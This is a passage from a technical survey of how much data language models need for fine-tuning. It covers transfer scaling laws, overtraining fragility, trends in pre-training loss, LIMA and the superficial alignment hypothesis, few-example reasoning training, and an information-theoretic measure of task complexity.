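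Some of their models started from random weights and trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of mostly English web pages, books and Wikipedia, then on Python. A third group's pre-training data was half text and half code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript. The Python came from public GitHub repositories, and the researchers kept 3% of it for testing. The largest model was about ten thousand times the size of the smallest, as was the largest Python dataset, and every model trained until it stopped improving. Fine-tuning here meant more next-token prediction on a new kind of text, without prompts, demonstrations or human judgements.

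### Effective data transferred

Suppose a pre-trained model, after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python, reaches a certain loss on the test code. A model of the same size that starts from random weights will need more Python to get there. Hernandez and colleagues call the extra amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$:

$$L_{\text{pre-trained}}(D_F) = L_{\text{scratch}}(D_F + D_T)$$

Across their experiments, $D_T$ followed a power law, a formula in which each quantity is raised to a fixed exponent:

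$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding vocabulary and position embeddings. For the models pre-trained on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. The law holds only when there is at most a tenth of the Python data a model of that size would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, $D_F^{\,\alpha}$ is 9.7 and $N^{\beta}$ is 774. Multiplying these together and then by $k$ gives 142 million characters, so pre-training on text was worth about 470 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of roughly 1,000 off their graph for the same case, so the law is accurate to perhaps a factor of two.

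With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises only to 215 million characters, and the multiple drops to about 70. The table also includes models whose pre-training data included other programming languages, for which $k$ is 210,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.096.

| Python for fine-tuning | Transferred from text | Multiple | Transferred from text and other code | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 470 | 545 million | 1,800 |
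| 3 million characters | 215 million | 72 | 681 million | 230 |

These multiples are averages over the whole fine-tuning set. One more character of Python is worth less than the average, because most of the transferred data would be there without it. Differentiating the law gives the value of that character as $1 + \alpha D_T / D_F$. For the text-trained model, this is about 86 characters of from-scratch training when the fine-tuning set has 300,000 characters, and 14 when it has 3 million.

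Larger pre-trained models learn more from the same small dataset. Making the model ten times larger multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4, roughly the same effect as using a hundred times more Python. With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size once data ran short, while pre-trained models kept improving.

### What the saving cost

Pre-training on a collection of 24 billion characters of text saved the 40-million-parameter model 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 characters of text for each character of Python saved. Training from scratch on Python reaches the same loss with less than 1% as much total data. Fine-tuning looks efficient here largely because the model had already learned from so much text. Pre-training still makes sense when text is easy to get and Python is scarce, and one pre-trained model can be used for many later tasks. The ratio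 of 170 may be too high, since Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether less text would have worked nearly as well.

Fine-tuning on a little Python apparently made much more of the model's earlier learning usable. If the law is extrapolated down to a single character of Python, pre-training is worth about 15 million characters to this model. The remaining 300,000 characters helped it as much as another 127 million would have helped a network without pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues did a similar calculation for a model the size of GPT-3. They estimated that 300 characters of examples would multiply its effective data by 2.8, and suggested that this might be why a few examples in a prompt help large models so much. They called the estimate speculative because it extends the law to models a hundred times larger than any they tested and treats examples in a prompt like training data.

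The pre-training text might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pre-training data. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, the addition would have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the benefit must have come from the English itself.

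The numbers cover only prediction loss on Python. They don't measure how often a model would write a working program, and they don't apply directly to preference labels. $D_T$ is hard even to define for a preference label, because a network with random weights produces no responses worth comparing. But Hernandez and colleagues named human preferences about summaries as a case where their approach might help. Someone deciding whether to buy more labels could fine-tune on 1% and 10% of the existing ones and see how quickly the gain was slowing.

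### More text or more fine-tuning data

Because the law has no term for the amount of pre-training, it can't settle whether the next unit of data should be text or Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied both. Working at the research organisation Epoch AI, he took 15 saved versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia, from different points in a pre-training run of 300 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them on samples of five datasets. He fitted the resulting losses with

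$$L(p, f) = \big(A\,p^{-a} + G\big)\, f^{-b} + E$$

where $p$ is the number of pre-training steps, $f$ the size of the fine-tuning set, and $E$ a floor that no amount of data can lower. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each dataset. As pre-training continues, $A\,p^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss that remains because of it.

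His fitted constants let us compare the marginal value of the two kinds of data, which we couldn't do in the earlier cases. The last two columns below show the share of the loss above the floor that doubling each kind of data alone would remove, starting from the fully pre-trained model.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap $G$ | Doubling pre-training | Doubling fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
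| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 8% | 4% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 6% | 10% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 3% | 8% |
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.570 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.548 | 0.6% | 15% |

Doubling the pre-training helps more for mathematics papers, but it does almost nothing for the encyclopedia, as one would expect of facts that appear nowhere else. Early in pre-training, however, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, doubling the pre-training would remove 17% of the encyclopedia's loss above the floor, twice as much as doubling the fine-tuning data would.

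Doubling the finished model's pre-training data, though, takes 300 billion more tokens of general text, while doubling the fine-tuning data takes at most a few hundred thousand. Per token, fine-tuning data helps far more on all five datasets, including mathematics. Pre-training can be the better use of money only because its tokens cost so much less, so Barnett treats the choice as a question of how to divide a budget.

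The gap $G$ is smaller for the cat genome than for the textbook, although DNA is nothing like English, so $G$ does not simply measure the distance between two kinds of data. Barnett attributes the genome's small gap to the sequence having little structure for any model to learn, which fits its high floor of 2.677. He tested only one size of model. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models transfer more, so the gap may well shrink as models grow.

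### When more pre-training does harm

Pre-training on English text hurt small models when Python was plentiful. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The pre-trained models still lagged with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size should need to get close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as though the weights had hardened and could no longer take in new information well. They had done little tuning to fix it, and thought that large models might behave differently.

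Four years later, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found harm in a setting closer to ordinary post-training. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on benchmarks up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall it was no better than a version with half the pre-training. In the earlier notation, $S(n, 0)$ rose with $n$ while $S(n, x)$ fell.

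To find out why, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, extra tokens improved the models more than they increased the damage from noise, but eventually they increased the damage more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

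In a toy network with two linear layers, they could calculate where the reversal comes. Such a network learns the features of its pre-training task one at a time, strongest first. If the $n$-th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, learning it lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. It also gives the noise something new to damage, at a cost of about $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by at least

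$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

which is positive as soon as $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, every further feature makes the disturbed network worse, because the features learned late are too weak to be worth their fragility.

Smaller updates during fine-tuning postpone the problem but also limit what the model can learn from the new data. Whether harm appears in practice depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer. In some of the small models, this rate fell too slowly, and performance got worse even on the fine-tuning task.

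This decline may depend on model size, since Springer and colleagues saw none in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller OLMo. A common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of compute recommends about 20. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts today's leading models at up to 100 times that ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, some of them may be in the range where it begins.

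Later work has looked for changes to pre-training that would reduce the problem. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports on nine versions of a billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, and stronger decay led to better fine-tuned models at every learning rate tried. The best base model was not always the best after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) recommends a higher peak learning rate, or a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little loss of performance.

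The cause is less certain. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) confirms that models forget more in fine-tuning the longer they are pre-trained, and links this to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. But when the researchers continued pre-training SmolLM3 with and without lowering the rate, they found no clear difference in fragility. They thought 2,000 steps was probably too few to tell.

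### Pre-training is improving too

All these comparisons assume a fixed method of pre-training, but the method has been changing quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase, held out of training. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which is the pre-training loss defined earlier, averaged per token and using natural logarithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

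METR has since put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also seems to have fallen faster this year, though less clearly.

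The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses per token before and after the change are not quite comparable. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

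Even so, the curve does not show that models now learn more from each token in pre-training. Its horizontal axis is the release date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, regrets that it isn't training compute. A developer can lower the loss by training a larger model on the same text, which uses the data more efficiently but may use compute no more efficiently, or even less so. Training the same model on more text also lowers the loss, without using either compute or data more efficiently. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up by applying accumulated research and a good deal of unused compute at once, which would make much of the sudden fall a matter of timing.

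Patel and Han measured efficiency more directly, though on small models. They combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on simple benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These figures measure efficiency per unit of compute, but most of the gain came from the choice of data, so a token of pre-training text from 2025 is probably worth considerably more than one from 2019. Patel and Han expect careful selection to help less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

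These loss curves don't show progress in post-training, because they measure models before that stage. On OpenAI's curve, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz attributes most of the progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated such gains for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on a broad capabilities index rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as they did for the best open models overall. That half includes gains from longer reasoning at the time of use as well as from better post-training, and Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading closed models.

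## LIMA: instruction following from 1,000 examples

OpenAI collected demonstrations or rankings for tens of thousands of prompts to make InstructGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a comparable assistant with 1,000 demonstrations. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on about 750,000 tokens of prompts and responses, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. Researchers still disagree about what the model's success implies.

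Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts but a single style of response, that of a helpful assistant. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. Another 50 examples came from a public collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. For the Stack Exchange examples, they chose top-voted answers and dropped any that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The votes are human preference judgements, so LIMA benefited from preferences, but only through the choice of which answers to imitate.

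Counting examples understates the size of LIMA's dataset. LIMA had a thirteenth as many demonstrations as InstructGPT but more tokens of demonstrated response, about 0.69 million compared with 0.55 million, because its responses averaged nearly 700 tokens and InstructGPT's averaged fewer than 50. The wikiHow articles supplied over half of LIMA's response tokens.

### How LIMA compared with other assistants

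Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57% of the time.

None of those four models shared LIMA's base model, so the comparisons mix the effects of post-training and pre-training. A fifth comparison avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's responses to that model's.

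The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA was less reliable on safety, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and having ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the resulting models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange data also worked better than wikiHow data, in which every prompt asks how to do something. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts but note that the two sites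 may differ in other ways.

Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no clear improvement. Much of the case for small datasets depends on this result, which comes from one small model, one data source and one automatic grader.

LIMA's original training data contained only single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set reduced this to 1 of 46 turns and raised the share of excellent responses from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with prescribed layouts, such as a product page with set headings, also seemed to help with other layouts. With these examples, LIMA could write a marketing plan with the sections a user had listed, although its training data contained no marketing plans.

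### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues argued from these results for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it which of the many formats it has already seen to use when answering people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, as it appeared to be here. Thirty dialogues also seem far too few to teach a network to converse from nothing, so the model presumably already had that ability.

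Success with few examples doesn't show that a model already had an ability, because pre-training may only have made it easy for a small dataset to teach the model something new. Suppose 50 examples taught a model to write in a newly invented cipher. The rule might fit on one line, yet the model could apply it to any text. The model wouldn't have learned the rule in pre-training, but it would have learned things that make the rule easy to pick up, such as the alphabet and the habit of looking for patterns.

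The word "almost" also leaves the hypothesis vague, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make it precise with a formal version measured in bits. LIMA's evaluation did not include a comparison with LLaMA before fine-tuning. If a base model already answered well with a suitable prompt, that would be more direct evidence that it had the ability before fine-tuning.

### What prompting alone can do

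Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for such evidence in two ways. They first had a fine-tuned chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, respond to 1,000 prompts by always choosing the most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The large disagreements mostly involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and were more common near the start of a response.

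These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. In a response of 200 tokens, the base model would have ranked a different token first about 45 times, and one token can turn an answer into a refusal. The base model also predicted each token from the chat model's preceding words, which it would not have when generating a response alone.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models by themselves, using a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens called URIAL. The prompt describes how a good assistant behaves and gives three sample questions with friendly, well-organised answers. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy. The table gives the average scores.

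| Model | Base model, simple prompt | Base model, URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three sample answers could hardly have taught a model what it needed to answer 1,000 unrelated prompts, so this result supports the hypothesis better than LIMA's does. Lin and colleagues limit the claim to the kinds of request they tested, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still require fine-tuning.

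URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, a more established test made up of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, while its official fine-tuned version scored 8.74. GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.99. Much of the gap came from the follow-up question, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04, compared with 7.96 on the first question. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and using two-turn examples recovered part of the loss for a smaller model.

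Some of URIAL's success also came from how the researchers generated text. With no sample answers, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the opening question when it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Adding URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

Zhao and colleagues then compared putting question-and-answer pairs in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same pairs. For Mistral-7B, the two methods worked about equally well on opening questions with up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, 20 to 30 examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 2,000 to 4,000. One example in the prompt can thus match around a hundred in training, at least for a single exchange, though the model has to process it again with every request. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, where training on single exchanges improved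 the answers and adding them to the prompt made the answers worse.

### When judges reward style

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people or models judging which response they prefer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that these judgments can be misleading. They fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

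The improvement disappeared on tests with right answers. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT's conversations lowered its score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did not help on this test or on tests of coding and academic knowledge, but a larger base model did.

Meanwhile, the imitators' style grew closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the base model's answer also contained one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator's did 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself contained one 83% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitator gave an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but the content was all wrong.

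These results suggest that crowd workers can miss a large gap in ability, so LIMA's win rates do not establish that it could do what GPT-4 could. But the results also support LIMA's hypothesis, because they fit the view that broad fine-tuning mainly changes style. Gudibande and colleagues likewise conclude that pre-training is the main source of ability. Narrow fine-tuning was more successful, with 6,000 generated questions like those in Natural Questions raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27.

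In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that combine two facts, its choices did match accuracy, so the bias depends on the task.

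### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether scores stop rising after a small number of examples, as they did in LIMA's ablation. They fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 15,000 examples and found that the score followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. The table shows the scores from the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B at 100 examples and at the full size of each training set.

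| Task | 100 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 62% (7,500 examples) |
| Questions combining two facts | 21% | 32% (2,700) |
| Coding | 33% | 40% (10,000) |
| Precise instructions, closely matched training data | 46% | 64% (5,000) |
| Precise instructions, loosely matched training data | 38% | 49% (15,000) |

Even instruction following, which LIMA's experiment tested, kept improving on a benchmark that checks whether responses meet stated constraints. The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to how ChatGPT grades helpfulness as to the model itself.

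The gain per example does fall steeply. Differentiating the law shows that one more example adds about $P/(bD)$ to the score. In mathematics, where $b$ is 7.66, this is about 0.046 percentage points at 100 examples and 0.001 at 7,500, a fortieth as much. The gain per example can therefore look like a plateau even while the score rises steadily. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since the score in mathematics would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples.

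Among the wrong answers, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This contradicts the idea that post-training affects only style. However, the model may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, so the result does not show that it learned to reason during fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively".

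Pre-training also strongly affected how much models gained from the examples. In the fits that compare model sizes, Llama-3-70B reaches about 53% in mathematics with 100 examples, and the 8-billion-parameter version needs about 2,500 to match it. In a later summary of his experiments, Raghavendra says that a little SFT is enough to make a model work in steps, and that further SFT is useful but inefficient.

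### The elicitation account

Lambert defends a broader form of the hypothesis that does not depend on small datasets. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and then makes the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose developers raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48 between releases while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

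He thinks LIMA was based on a good intuition but reached the wrong conclusion. A few thousand examples can transform a model's style and greatly raise its scores in chat evaluations, but these gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. Elicitation also doesn't have to be superficial. Reinforcement learning on math problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on many other tests.

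Very large fine-tuning sets are the main evidence against Lambert's view. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, and scores were still rising at that size, as one would expect if the examples were teaching new skills. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves far more. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but considers it much less efficient than drawing out skills the model already has.

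Lambert also admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pre-training. That assumption is a reasonable default for someone deciding how to train a model, but it is hard to refute as a scientific claim, because almost any success can be explained as eliciting something that was already on the web.

### Reasoning from about 1,000 examples

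In early 2025 two groups extended LIMA's approach to competition mathematics, where scores don't depend on judges' preferences. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long, carefully checked solutions. The table compares the result with fine-tuning on two larger datasets and with fine-tuning an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples.

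| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThoughts, 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | NuminaMath, 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO, 817 examples | 10.0 | 60.4 |

The last row is the best evidence that the examples worked because of what the model had already learned. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the much richer mathematical and coding data in Qwen2.5's pre-training, though the two models also differ in their post-training.

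The result also depended on training that the count of 817 examples leaves out. The developers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already post-trained it. Ye and colleagues picked the problems from tens of millions of candidates, using strong reasoning models to find difficult ones, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote many of the solutions. The examples thus passed on some of what those models had gained from large-scale reinforcement learning.

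In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Qwen's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500. They then lengthened its reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait", which raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training.

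Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct. Examples with so many wrong answers can still show a model how to reason at length and check its work, though they seem a poor way to teach mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues believe the model already had this ability and that fine-tuning "activates it", and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the ability as latent in the pre-trained weights.

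Choosing the 1,000 questions carefully mattered. A model trained on 1,000 random questions from the same pool of 59,000 scored 36.7% on AIME. A model trained on the whole pool scored 53.3%, solving one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000, but its training took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. Because the test has so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two models runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the whole pool, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit from the extra data.

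Models fine-tuned on more examples scored higher on AIME. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3%, and a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 scored 72.6%. Their examples came from different and perhaps better teacher models, so quantity may explain only part of the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result.

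Similar claims followed about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *LIMI* (2025) reports a score of about 57% on a group of benchmarks for a model trained on 78 examples, against 33.7% for one trained on 7,610 examples from another source. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, deriving conditions on a dataset's size and quality under which training on a selected part gives fewer errors than training on all of it. Its experiments used image classification, not language models. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount, and that adding data sometimes does harm.

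Part of the advantage of small sets may come from repetition. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 either on 51,200 long solutions once each or on 400 solutions 128 times each. With the same amount of training, the model trained on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on AIME and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The gains levelled off once the model had memorised its examples. A large dataset seen once can therefore produce a worse model than a small one repeated many times, because the model has not learned the large one thoroughly, even if the extra examples are useful.

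Training on small sets can also leave weaknesses that don't show up in benchmark scores. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 3-billion-parameter Qwen models could recover after being given misleading reasoning. In models trained on 600 or 800 examples chosen as in LIMO, this ability varied widely between checkpoints, even those with similar benchmark scores. It varied very little in models trained on 8,000 or more examples.

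## Counting in bits what it takes to adapt a model to a task

The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to compare because it comes in different units. LIMA used 1,000 examples, URIAL used a single prompt, and other researchers trained a small adapter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three into bits by asking how long a program would have to be to make a given model do a task well.

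### Task complexity

A task, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $\mathcal{S}$ that scores an output for a given input. In school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and $\mathcal{S}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ on task $T$ is its average over inputs, which here is simply the share of problems it solves:

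$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathcal{S}(x, P(x))\big]$$

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \big\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\big\}$$

A program that solves word problems by itself must contain everything it needs of English and arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. It may be much shorter if it can use the weights $\theta$ of a language model without their counting towards its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ for the shortest length in that case, and define the information the model contains about the task as the difference:

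$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

This difference can't be negative, because a program doesn't have to use the weights. It also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights by more than a constant, because a program can include the whole model.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can find at each program length, without setting a cut-off for a short program or a good score. This replaces the vague "almost" in LIMA's version with something measurable. But because the hypothesis now has no threshold, no single result could refute it.

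No general procedure can compute task complexity. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. But the complexity is at most the length of any program that works, so all the measured complexities are upper limits, which a shorter program might lower. Finding a short program without a pre-trained model is even harder, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate $C(T_\delta)$ or the difference $I$. The claim that school mathematics is complex to begin with remains an assumption, though a very plausible one.

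### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

The simplest programs put a fixed prompt before every question. The prompt contains a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, as in URIAL. Each program stores the prompt compressed by arithmetic coding with the language model's predictions, and runs the same model to recover it. The compressed prompt takes up about as many bits as the model's total prediction loss on the text.

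Other programs store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers anything. The model compresses each batch of examples just before training on it, so later batches tend to take fewer bits as the model learns from earlier ones. When the program runs, it decodes a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next.

A program can also store the weights of a finished adapter, at 16 bits each, instead of training one. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, has 8,192 weights for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, so it takes 131,072 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA shortens the program by learning how many weights each matrix needs and how precisely to store them.

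Measured this way, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest, with some variation between models and tasks. This order is to be expected, because a prompt takes few bits but holds only a few examples. An adapter takes many bits however little it has learned, but it can hold the result of training on all 395,000 mathematics examples that Vergara-Browne and colleagues had available.

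In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compressed the change that fine-tuning makes to a model to about 1 bit per weight, and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, that would still be 3 billion bits. The mathematics training set takes about 30 million bits, so it describes the same change with a hundredth as many.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that reasoning is more than superficial, because training only a model's output layer did not give good mathematics scores. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it produced long programs with low scores. Other methods score higher with fewer bits, so the failure of output-layer training is weak evidence about how much information the task needs.

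### How many bits the models needed

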